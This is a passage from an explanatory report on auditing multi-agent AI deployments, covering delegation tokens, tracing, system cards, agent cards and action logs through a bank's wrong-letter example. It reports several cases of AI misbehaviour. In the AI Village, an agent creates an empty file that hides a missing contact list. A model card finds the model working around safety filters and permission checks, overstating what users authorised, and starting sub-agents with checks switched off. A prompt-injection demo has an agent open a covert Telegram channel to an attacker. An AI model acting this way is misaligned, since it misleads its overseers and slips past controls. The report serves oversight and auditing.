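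With token exchange, every delegation goes through a central server. This adds delay, but the server can log each request and can refuse it. Formats called Biscuits and Macaroons let an agent add restrictions to its own token and pass the restricted token to another agent without contacting the server. This suits fast-changing groups of agents, but no central log records the delegation, so the bank would have to find it in the token itself or in the agents' own logs.

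Withdrawing authority from a long delegation chain is also difficult. Under the token exchange standard, cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it. The bank could shut off the correspondence agent and later find from the log that its sub-agent had kept reading records with a token that was still valid. South found no clear way to cancel tokens immediately when agents have passed them on offline, although standards for broadcasting security events between systems may help. He also suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of uses, and the lookup sub-agent needs only one.

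Reid and colleagues describe a related failure in which someone stops a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running. They recommend that the supervisor pass the shutdown signal to its sub-agents, and that a time limit be set for them in case it doesn't.

OAuth is also designed for software that acts for one person at a time. In an example from South, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent uses the officer's permissions, so it reveals salary data that most of the group is not allowed to see. Ideally, the agent would use only the permissions that everyone in the chat shares, but South found no widely used protocol for agents that serve a group.

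The same assumption makes the record misleading. Suppose one mortgage employee asks a shared agent for a letter, and a colleague then tells it to use a different balance. The token can name only one subject, probably whoever connected the agent to the database, so the bank needs to keep a separate log of who sent each instruction.

Some work also continues after the user has gone home. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over days or weeks. An ordinary token would expire long before the agent finished. The token exchange standard allows for a refresh token, which software can use to get new access tokens while the user is away. But if the agent uses those tokens to impersonate the user, the log may show the user reading customer records at three in the morning or during a holiday.

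South would rather give such an agent its own lasting identity and have it ask a person to approve exceptional steps. A protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication can send the request to that person's phone while the agent continues with other work. The person's answer also gives the bank a record of the approval. However, a lasting identity can do more damage if it is stolen.

Authority can also change during a long job. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, then agrees to a price above $10,000. A log that recorded only the original approval would make this purchase look legitimate, so the log needs to show the limit in force when the agent agreed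 to the price.

### Following one task across several agents

The token for the customer database shows on whose authority the sub-agent read a record. A trace can add what the correspondence agent asked the sub-agent to find and what happened to the record afterwards. When a job starts, software gives it a random trace identifier. Each step gets its own identifier and records the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. Agents pass these identifiers along with their requests, and each recipient copies them into its own log. Engineers have long used this method, called distributed tracing, to follow a request through many separate programs.

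The trace of the wrong letter might look like this, with the same trace identifier on every row:

| Step | Parent | Written by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Correspondence agent's harness | Employee 4417 asks for a letter to customer 20817, Mrs Okafor |
| 2 | 1 | Correspondence agent's harness | Starts the sub-agent with the message "Find the mortgage record for Mrs Okafor" |
| 3 | 2 | Sub-agent's harness | Receives the message and searches the database by surname |
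| 4 | 3 | Customer database | Returns the record of customer 20871, another Mrs Okafor |
| 5 | 1 | Correspondence agent's harness | Receives the record; the model drafts the letter |
| 6 | 1 | Correspondence agent's harness | Sends the draft to the layout service |
| 7 | 6 | Layout service | Returns the finished document |
| 8 | 1 | Correspondence agent's harness | Emails the document to customer 20817 |

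The problem is easy to find when the rows are side by side. The employee supplied a customer number, but the correspondence agent left it out of its message, so the sub-agent found the wrong Mrs Okafor.

Now suppose that each agent logs only its own actions, without shared identifiers. The sub-agent's log shows a request for Mrs Okafor's record and a successful search for a Mrs Okafor. The correspondence agent's log shows that it asked for a record and received one. Both logs are accurate, but the bank would have to match them by time. Three instances may have started several lookups in the same second, and the clocks on different machines may differ by a second or more, so the bank could easily attach somebody else's lookup to this letter.

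Both agents in a hand-off (when one agent passes work to another) should log the content. Software between them may shorten a message or remove personal data, so the sender's copy doesn't prove what arrived. If the bank had only the receiver's copy, it couldn't tell whether the sender omitted the customer number or something removed it on the way. Reid and colleagues also suggest logging what the receiving agent inferred from a message, to help find where a false detail first appeared, though they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it acts on.

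Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand off requests using a form with fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would have found the empty fields and asked for the missing details.

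They cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, including withheld information and failure to ask for clarification. A form lets the receiving agent, and anyone who later reads the log, see what information is missing. If the bank's lookup form had required a customer number, the sub-agent couldn't have started with only a surname. But a form can't ensure that both sides mean the same thing by a field. Reid and colleagues warn that two companies may use a field called "authorised" differently.

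A trace identifier doesn't prove who carried out a step, because any program can copy, drop or reuse one. The bank should log the identity from the access token next to it. A simple parent link also records only what started a step, but a step may use material from several places. If a second sub-agent had supplied the interest rate, the draft in step 5 would depend on two lookups, and the log would need a link to each. The record that Liu and colleagues propose also covers only straight chains, not cases where several paths meet at one agent.

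### From one organisation to the open internet

All of this assumes that the bank can decide what everyone logs. Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them. A system's tier affects which records an investigator can expect to get.

| Tier | Who makes the rules | Records within reach | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
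| Singular governance | One organisation runs every agent | Every agent's log, token and hand-off, if the organisation kept them | Whatever it chose not to log |
| Federated governance | Several organisations share an agreed framework | The organisation's own logs, plus what the agreement makes others share | How the other agents work and what they did internally |
| Open environment | No central authority | The organisation's own logs, plus whatever others volunteer | Often, who the other party was |

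With singular governance, the bank can solve most of these problems with existing tools. It can issue separate identities, require delegation tokens and put a trace identifier on every step, but large organisations may find this harder than the tier suggests. Reid and colleagues point out that a division or team can be its own governing authority, so two departments of one bank might have to agree on shared records much as two companies would.

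One outside agent is enough to move a system out of this tier. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations that built a system to deal with people may not notice when a supplier or customer starts using an agent. If the layout service replaced its staff or ordinary software with an agent, the bank's own systems might stay the same.

The usual failure between organisations is that each company logs its own agents and nobody can join the records across the boundary. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. They suggest a shared identity system, a shared tamper-evident log, and a rule that each participant signs the record of its own agents' actions. Signing commits a participant to its account of what happened and makes it harder to offer a different one later, though it doesn't prove that the actions happened.

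Even without the layout service's cooperation, the bank can check whether the service introduced an error by comparing the draft it sent with the document that came back, provided it keeps both. If the balance was right in the draft and wrong in the document, the error arose at the service. The bank would still need the service's own log to find out how, so the contract should oblige the service to record the bank's job reference and hand over the matching entries after an incident.

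On the open internet, even the other party's identity may be unavailable. Reid and colleagues note that a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer. Technical standards for such identities exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the identities. They compare this with website security, where a free service called Let's Encrypt made certificates almost universal.

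Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If the bank's agent dealt with one of these agents, the bank could have a complete record of the messages and still not know who had sent them. The agent could also come back later under another name.

### Channels that no message log covers

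Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of 93 addresses, instead of reporting that the list was missing.

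From then on, every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours on it, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list. The chat log would contain o3's original request, but it wouldn't show each agent finding the file and drawing the wrong conclusion. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling shared files with who created them and on what evidence, which would distinguish an empty file made by an agent from a genuine export.

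The bank's letter could have a similar cause. Suppose one instance of the correspondence agent finishes a letter and saves it in a shared folder as a template, with the customer's balance still in it. A week later, another instance copies the letter and forgets to replace the balance. The two jobs have different trace identifiers, different employees and no hand-off. The bank can connect them only if it logs file reads and writes as well as messages, and if each read entry includes the file's version and the run that wrote it.

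Agents can also coordinate through public information, such as prices. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. These algorithms weren't language models. They could respond to each other's prices but couldn't send each other messages, so investigators would have found no agreement in message logs.

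An agent may open a new channel while it is running. In a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, hidden instructions caused an agent to set up a new chat connection, through which it then received messages from an attacker on Telegram. A log that covered only approved channels would have missed the conversation. Reid and colleagues recommend letting agents connect only to services on an approved list. The bank could also log all network traffic at the edge of its systems, which would at least make unplanned connections visible.

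Taint tracing could cover many of these cases. Software labels each piece of data with its origin, and the label stays with the data through every later step. At the bank, the saved letter would still have the first customer's label when the second instance opened it. The labels become less informative once a model has read several documents, because the software can't tell which of them influenced the model's output and, to be safe, has to put every label on it.

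### Permission and causation

A delegation chain shows who authorised each agent, but it does not establish what caused an error. In the bank's case, the employee authorised the correspondence agent, the agent authorised the sub-agent, and a customer received the wrong letter. Reid and colleagues distinguish principal attribution, which identifies who authorised an agent's action, from causal attribution, which identifies which agent brought about the outcome, and the two answers can differ.

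| What went wrong | Chain in the database token | Where the wrong figures came from |
|---|---|---|
| The employee entered the wrong customer number | Employee, correspondence agent, sub-agent | The employee |
| The layout service returned another job's document | Employee, correspondence agent, sub-agent | The layout service |
| The agent copied a balance from a letter in the shared folder | Employee, correspondence agent, sub-agent | Another instance, working for a different employee |
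| Hidden instructions in a customer's earlier letter changed the agent's draft | Employee, correspondence agent, sub-agent | Whoever wrote the instructions |

The chain is the same in every row, so the bank can't use it to work out which of these happened. In three rows, the chain doesn't include the source of the error. The layout service never needed access to the database, and the author of the hidden instructions had no authority from anyone.

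The employee's authorisation was in one sense a cause of the letter, because the sub-agent couldn't have read any record without it. But the same is true of every correct letter the agent wrote for her, so her authorisation doesn't explain why this one was wrong. Permissions are more useful for explaining why an error was possible. If the sub-agent found the wrong Mrs Okafor, the bank should ask why the token let it read every customer's record when the job required only one.

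A trace gives better evidence of the cause, but it doesn't prove it on its own either. "Parent" means only that one step started another. The trace may show that the agent received customer 20871's record before it wrote the draft, but not that the wrong balance came from that record. If the bank compares the figures and they match, and the balance appears nowhere else in the model's input, that is strong evidence that the record was the source. Where the evidence is less clear, finding the agent at fault requires other methods, such as rerunning the task with one step changed.

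Reid and colleagues describe cases in which harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and an investigator can attribute it only to the agents as a group. They recommend deciding in advance who is accountable, and the bank has done so by naming a sponsor. The head of mortgage correspondence could then apologise to both customers and stop the agent on the day of the complaint, while engineers were still working out where the balance came from.

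## What a system card says about a deployed agent

The trace of the wrong letter shows that the sub-agent searched the customer database by surname. The investigator also needs a description of the agent as the bank set it up, because the trace doesn't show whether the bank meant the sub-agent to search that way, whether anyone had tested such searches, or whether an employee should have read the letter before it went out. People call this description a system card, but they also use the term for the much longer document that the model's supplier publishes about the model itself.

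### From model cards to system cards

The system card goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, most of them at Google. They proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should also publish a page or two explaining what the model is for, what data it learned from, how well it works and where people shouldn't use it. They worried that a good average score could hide poor results for some groups of people. One of their sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, broke down its errors by age and gender.

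A smile detector does one job, so a description of the model covers most of what a buyer needs. Chatbots and agents also have instructions, filters and tools around the model, and developers now publish system cards that cover some of these. Chan and colleagues point out that one system, such as ChatGPT, can run on several models, and they count model cards as a kind of system card. Developers use "model card" and "system card" loosely. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a change from "model card" to "system card", but an entry four days later refers to the previous model's "model card".

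A few developers' system cards describe a whole agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists the agent's tools, which include a browser, a terminal for running code with limited network access, and connections to outside sources such as Google Drive. An investigator could use the list to work out where wrong data might have come in. The card for a model that businesses rent can't contain such a list for each customer, because every customer connects the model to different tools.

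### What a customer can learn from the developer's card

Suppose the bank's agent runs on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. It covers both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, and identifies which one Anthropic used in each test.

Much of the card concerns dangers that a mortgage department can ignore, such as help with making biological weapons, but some findings matter for letters to customers. The model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, make up inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. It is somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify, so the bank shouldn't count on it to refuse an employee who pretends to have a manager's approval. On factual questions that it had to answer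 from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones. The additional wrong answers are a good reason to make the agent take every balance from the database.

Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company. In rare cases the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started sub-agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic found these events in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. If the bank's agents wrote 2,000 letters a day and each letter took five responses, a rate of 0.01% would mean one such event a day. The bank's rate could be far lower or higher because its tools, permissions and jobs are different from Anthropic's, but the finding is still a reason to check and log each sub-agent's permissions.

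Attack success rates have the same limitation. Hidden instructions in a customer's earlier letter could have caused the bank's error, and developers test for such attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that such instructions succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against one version of GPT-5.6. TechRepublic notes that this is the success rate in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. The bank's risk also depends on how often anyone tries an attack and what the agent can do after one succeeds.

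An agent's behaviour also depends on the customer's own instructions. On Anthropic's chat website, the company's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A bank that builds its own agent writes its own instructions, so it can't assume it will get the same improvement. Tools can also cause problems that have little to do with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card for the next version, in which teams testing the model on scientific work reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to particular products and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's abilities.

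The bank itself has to document that its lookup tool accepts a surname without a customer number and that the sub-agent can read every customer's record, because Anthropic couldn't have known either fact.

### The in-house system card

An in-house system card is the document in which an organisation describes an agent as it has deployed it. The bank can't simply copy a standard form. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of what developers disclose about their agents, knew of no comparable framework for documenting agents besides the one they and their predecessors had made for the Index. A short card for the correspondence agent might look like this:

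| Field | Entry for the bank's agent | Investigator's question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and card version | Correspondence agent, card version 7, in force from 5 October 2026 | Which agent acted? (the template only) |
| Purpose | Writing to mortgage customers about payments and balances, at an employee's request | For whom? |
| Sponsor | Head of mortgage correspondence | For whom? (who answers for the agent) |
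| Model and version | Claude Fable 5.1 | Which agent acted? Why? |
| Prompt and tool versions | Instructions 31, record lookup 12, layout connection 4, email 9 | Why? |
| Data access | Correspondence agent: mortgage customers. Lookup sub-agent: all customers | With what permissions? |
| Permitted actions | Look up a record, draft a letter, send it for layout, email it | With what permissions? |
| Forbidden actions | Changing a record (the database refuses). Including another customer's data (instructions only) | With what permissions? |
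| Approval points | An employee reads letters about missed payments. No approval for other letters | With what permissions? |
| Tests run | 400 letters to invented customers, all with different surnames, using card version 6 | Why? |
| Known failures | Sometimes rounds interest rates. Accepts unverified claims of authority, according to the developer | Why? |
| Where the logs are | Harness log and database access log at the bank; layout service's log on request | Doing what? |

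The investigator can learn several things from the system card in five minutes. The agent's purpose covers only mortgage customers, but its sub-agent can read everyone's records. Nobody had to read a routine letter about a new payment, so there is no missing approval to look for. The tests never included two customers with the same surname, so the bank did not notice that the lookup could return the record of a different Mrs Okafor.

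The card can't show which of the three copies wrote the letter, which employee asked for it or which record came back, and only refers the investigator to the logs for those details. Its "Why?" entries also only suggest explanations to check. A gap in the tests helps explain why the bank missed a fault, but the investigator still needs the trace to establish that this fault occurred.

The entry on forbidden actions shows why a card should specify what enforces each rule. The database rejects any attempt to change a record, whatever the model does. The rule against including another customer's data is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, so the model can break it by mistake. If the card simply listed both actions as forbidden, the head of mortgage correspondence might reasonably think the bank had blocked both.

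An organisation that buys a ready-made agent may be unable to complete some of the fields. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot Breeze, which lets businesses create agents by filling in templates. HubSpot's software automatically chooses an OpenAI model, so a customer might only be able to write "an OpenAI model, chosen by HubSpot" under "model and version". HubSpot and its customer each contribute to the agent, and neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed. The approval field should record the setting for that agent, not the product's default, because Breeze requires approval by default but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it.

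### Agent Cards and bills of materials

A supplier who promises an "agent card" may mean something other than a system card. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different makers find each other and exchange work. An agent that uses it publishes an Agent Card, a small machine-readable file, at a standard location on its web server. Google Cloud's protocol reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, defines the card as a "self-describing manifest", so the description comes from the agent's own side.

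specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, which include a name, a description, a version, the formats that the agent accepts and returns, and its skills. If the bank's layout service used an agent, a shortened version of its Agent Card might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Letter Layout Agent",
  "description": "Sets letters in a client's house style",
  "version": "2.3.0",
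  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/pdf"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "layout-letter",
    "name": "Lay out a letter",
    "description": "Returns a finished letter in seconds",
    "tags": ["letters", "banking"]
  }]
}
```

The bank's agent could use the skills field in the service's Agent Card to decide whether to send the service a draft. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, says that an agent that distributes work reads this field when it chooses where to send a job, and describes the field's examples as "closer to product copy than to documentation". The bank's investigator would want to know how the service keeps one client's documents apart from another's, but the Agent Card has no required field for that.

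The omission is deliberate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, so agents can work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. Storyteq, a company that publishes Agent Cards for its own agents, warns developers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or choice of model, since it controls access to tools separately. Companies have good reasons to keep such details from each other, but those details are most of what the bank needs in a record of its own agent. An Agent Card can carry a digital signature, which would help the bank check who published the card but not whether its description is true.

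A bill of materials is a list of components. Software companies borrowed the idea from manufacturing so that they could look up every product containing a shared piece of code when someone finds a flaw in it. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also list AI models and datasets. For the correspondence agent, the list would include the model, the harness and the code libraries behind each tool. If the library that matches customers' names had a bug, the bank could find all its agents that use it. But the list leaves out the agent's purpose, its sponsor and which letters an employee has to approve. The in-house card can link to the bill of materials, which is likely to be far longer.

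### How much suppliers disclose

The bank relies on its suppliers for some of the card's contents. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Seven of them filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information, and at least one other person checked every entry. The team then gave the developers four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments.

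Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Those fields have 240 entries across the 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries | Entries with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 104 | 69 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 96 | 42 (44%) |

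Enterprise platforms, the type a bank is most likely to buy, had the largest share of gaps. According to Staufer and colleagues, the suppliers of these platforms treat safety mainly as compliance and data security. Their customers may get a certificate for the supplier's security controls, but not a test of how often the agent confuses two people.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use). Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information about external testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in just one. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer criticises developers for focusing on the language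 model and disclosing little about the agent built on it, even though safety-critical behaviour comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies.

A gap in the Index means the researchers found nothing public. The developer may have run tests and kept the results private, and some suppliers may show a large customer more than they publish, so the bank should ask before it signs a contract. The Index also leaves out agents that companies build only for their own use, so it can't show how many organisations keep in-house cards or how good those cards are.

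The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The second edition used different criteria and covered fewer agents in more detail, so comparing them doesn't show whether disclosure has improved.

### Agent profiles and deployment cards

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (August 2026) proposed two further documents, drawing on a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu work at the Center for AI Safety.

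The first document is an agent profile, which a third party would hold in a registry so that other organisations could consult it before dealing with the agent. It would have four standard parts:

- An "agent bill of materials", covering the models, the provider and the evaluations that the model or agent has been through. This is broader than an ordinary bill of materials, which has no test results.
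- The principal, meaning the person or organisation legally responsible for the agent.
- The authorisation, meaning what the agent may do and who approved it.
- Extra fields that depend on the setting, such as a general description of what the agent is trying to achieve.

Another company could ignore the profile, confirm only that the agent had a registered principal, or ask for particular parts. The layout service might need to know just that the bank's agent had a registered principal. A company that received a large payment instruction from an agent would have reason to ask who had approved it. The bank could take much of the profile from its in-house card and leave out the list of known failures.

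Hadfield and colleagues want the identity system to track changes in an agent's authorisation over time. They leave open who would check that the rest of the profile is true and still matches the agent. Without such checks, a registry could hold thousands of profiles that nobody has looked at since registration.

The second document is a model deployment card, which AI companies would publish regularly, perhaps every quarter. Existing system cards rely mainly on tests before release, which can miss behaviour that is rare or hard to measure in advance. The deployment card would cover how the model was used and behaved after release. For use by customers, the card might report misuse, attempts to get round safeguards, and the model's reliability and honesty. For use within the AI company, it might report how often agents cheated on tasks, tried to escape their restrictions or colluded.

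Developers already publish some of this at release. Anthropic's figure for permission workarounds is one example, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on the model's internal deployment. Hadfield and colleagues argue that AI companies already have most of the data, and that if one company published regular cards, others would feel pressure to follow. That may work for some measures, but a voluntary deployment card could easily leave out the less flattering numbers, because capability results had been published for nine of the 30 agents in the Index, often without safety evaluations.

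A quarterly card might also come too late for its readers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1's card. A quarterly card for the period ending in September would have covered one month of Fable 5.1, and the next would have appeared after the model's successor.

The bank could keep its own small deployment card, with the number of letters, corrections, blocked emails and complaints for each version of the agent.

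### When the card no longer matches the agent

A system card describes what somebody intended or believed on the day of writing, and the agent can change the next day. Anthropic published cards for Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, and released Fable 5.2 in November. Models can also change without getting a new name. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the page where the company collects its cards, lists two updates for GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. For the earlier one, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports a new round of safety tests, including tests of whether the models obey restrictions. If the bank's card listed only "GPT-6 Luna" under "model and version", an investigator couldn't tell which update the agent was using.

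Changes inside the bank are harder to keep up with. An engineer may add a tool, a manager may drop an approval step during a busy week, or the agent may inherit a new permission from its template. An out-of-date card may be worse than no card. If it still lists an approval step that the bank has removed, the investigator could spend a day looking for the employee who approved the letter when nobody did.

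One remedy is to give each card a version number and keep the old versions. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and revised it two days later. The changelog includes corrections, such as fixes to charts labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and a new description of a safeguard whose behaviour Anthropic had changed. An investigator needs to tell these apart, because a correction means that the old card was wrong from the start, while a product change means that it was right until a particular time. The bank's changelog should label each entry as a correction or a product change, and give the time the agent changed as well as the time someone edited the card.

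Version numbers only help if someone remembers to update the card. The bank can rely less on memory by having software copy the model, the instruction and tool versions, and the permissions from the agent's configuration (the settings that the harness reads when it starts the agent). People still have to write the purpose, name the sponsor and describe known failures.

A card generated from an agent's settings will include any mistakes in them. If an engineer gives the lookup sub-agent access to all customers by mistake, the software will put "all customers" in the data access field. The bank therefore also needs a written statement of the access it intended, and a check that compares that statement with the card. The check would have found, possibly months before the wrong letter went out, that a sub-agent had access to savings customers while working for an agent that writes only to mortgage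 customers.

The configuration also cannot show changes on the supplier's side. If the bank's settings request "the latest version" of a model, the wording on the generated card will stay the same when the model changes. The bank should request a specific version where the supplier offers one, and otherwise record whatever version the supplier's service reports with each response.

Test results become outdated when an agent changes, and automatically generated cards can hide this. The bank tested 400 letters under version 6 of the card. It then switched to a new model and issued version 7, which carried over the results. Version 7 shows that the tests were done under version 6, so a careful reader can see that nobody has tested the new model in this agent. If the generating software had copied only "400 letters, passed", the reader could not have known this. It is safer to clear the test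 field whenever the model, the instructions or a tool changes, and fill it in again after new tests.

The harness should also write the card version on every log entry, so that an investigator opens the card that applied when the agent acted. The version number alone shows only which card the harness associated with the agent, so the bank can add a hash of the current configuration to each entry and compare it with the hash for that version of the card. If an engineer had added a tool on Friday without issuing a new card, the hashes would differ on the first letter after the change, and the bank could stop the agent until someone updated the card.

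## What an action log has to contain

The bank's investigator can use the card version in a log entry to find the right description of the agent, but the rest of the entry has to show what the agent did. For the lookup behind the wrong letter, "14:31, record lookup, succeeded" would be accurate but nearly useless, because it omits what the sub-agent searched for and whose record came back. Whether the bank has those details depends on where in its systems it logs each action and which fields it keeps.

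### Where to log an action

Software can log the same action at four layers.

| Layer | What it can record about the letter | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model input and output | Everything the model had in its prompt, its draft and its requests for tools | Whether those tools ever ran |
| Harness step | The order of the steps, sub-agents started, approvals, errors and retries | What happened inside the database or the layout service |
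| Tool call and result | The search terms, the record that came back, the text of the email | What led the model to ask for the call |
| Receiving system's own log | The query that the database ran, the message that the mail server delivered | Which letter the query was for, unless the agent passed on an identifier |

These layers can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. A tool call in the model's output is only a request. If the harness blocks a call to send an email, or crashes before running it, the model's output will still contain the email even though it was never sent.

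The tool's log and the receiving system's log can also differ. Suppose the lookup tool turns a surname into a database query and adds an instruction to return only the first match. The tool's log would show "Okafor" going in and record 20871 coming out. Only the database's log would show the added instruction, which would explain why nobody noticed that the bank had two customers called Mrs Okafor.

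To answer most questions about the letter, the bank needs the harness steps and the tool calls. Because the harness doesn't write the receiving systems' logs, those logs are a useful check on both.

A company often has to switch this logging on. Claude Code can export traces that link each prompt to the model requests and tool calls it triggers, but this tracing is off by default. Suppliers have also begun to offer records from their own systems. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic launched a public beta in October that sends traces from its platform to a customer's monitoring tools. That could save the bank some work on the model layer, but the bank would still have to log what its own database and mail server did.

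### The fields of an entry

A full entry for the lookup might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 October 2026, 14:31:07 |
| Agent and instance | lookup-subagent-9c2e, started by correspondence-agent-2 |
| Principal | employee-4417 |
| Action | Record lookup |
| Arguments | Surname: Okafor |
| Result | Customer record 20871 |
| Policy decision | Allowed under access rule 12 |
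| Approval | Not required |
| Versions | Card 7, instructions 31, record lookup 12, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Parent step | Step 2 of this letter's trace |

An investigator needs the arguments and the result of a tool call to work out what happened. A status of "succeeded" shows only that the tool ran without an error, which can be true even if it fetched the wrong customer's record. The log entry doesn't need to include the whole record if the database keeps old versions, because an investigator can find it again from the customer number.

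The policy decision should include the rule that the software applied, since the bank may have changed its rules by the time anyone investigates.

Approvals are easiest to check when the log records them as separate entries. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a confirmation event has its own identifier, a result of "allow" or "deny", and the identifier of the tool call it applies to. The bank should also record who approved the action and a hash of the text they saw. Without the hash, an employee could approve a correct draft, the layout service could return a different document, and the log would still show the letter as approved.

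Writing "Not required" is useful because a blank field could mean either that the letter needed no approval or that nobody logged one.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

A bank that buys software from several companies will want all the logs to use the same field names. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that develops common formats for traces and other operating data. It calls each step in a trace a span, which has a start time, an end time and named attributes. Its conventions for generative AI define the attributes for model requests, agents and tool calls.

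OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines attributes for an agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation it belongs to. It records the requested model separately from the model that produced the response, which helps when a supplier changes which model a name refers to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the tool-call span.

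| Field at the bank | OpenTelemetry attribute | When software should record it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id` | When applicable, on the agent's span |
| Action | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Only if the user opts in |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Only if the user opts in |
| Error | `error.type` | If the operation failed |
| Principal, policy decision, approval | None in either document | |

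The bank can add attributes of its own for the last row, but other companies' software won't know what they mean.

Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions doesn't record instructions, inputs or outputs by default. OpenTelemetry gives sensible reasons for this, including storage costs, privacy rules and the need to let engineers monitor a system without letting them read customers' data. But a bank that keeps the default will get log entries something like "record lookup, succeeded".

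The software can either put the content in the span itself or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry considers the first option best for settings such as testing, and recommends the second for live systems with sensitive data because content stored separately can have its own access controls. References would suit the bank well, although the document still listed a common format for them as work to be done.

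Products vary in what they capture. When an organisation sets up its own collector for Claude's add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook, Anthropic sends that collector the prompt text, the tool inputs and outputs, and the addresses of documents. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, captures content only if an administrator switches this on. Even then, it leaves out the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), so an investigator would need to get that from somewhere else.

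Sampling can also leave gaps. Engineers who use traces to find slow software often keep only a fraction of them, since a sample is enough to spot a pattern. But investigating a customer's complaint about a letter requires the trace for that letter, and if the bank keeps one trace in ten, it will probably have discarded it.

The conventions are unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so they could develop independently. As of 21 August, they still had "Development" status and no official release. The attributes described above come from the text before the move, so some names may have changed.

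Earlier versions of the conventions changed often. Greptime (2026) lists revisions in each of five successive versions, including one that replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A saved search for the old name would miss every entry recorded under the new one without warning, so the bank should record which version its software uses.

Each agent framework also needs separate work to support the conventions, because someone has to find where the framework carries out each operation and match that operation to the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes tests in which a team of AI agents does much of this work. A separate program checks the resulting data against the conventions, and engineers review the agents' plan and code.

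### Five conditions for an audit

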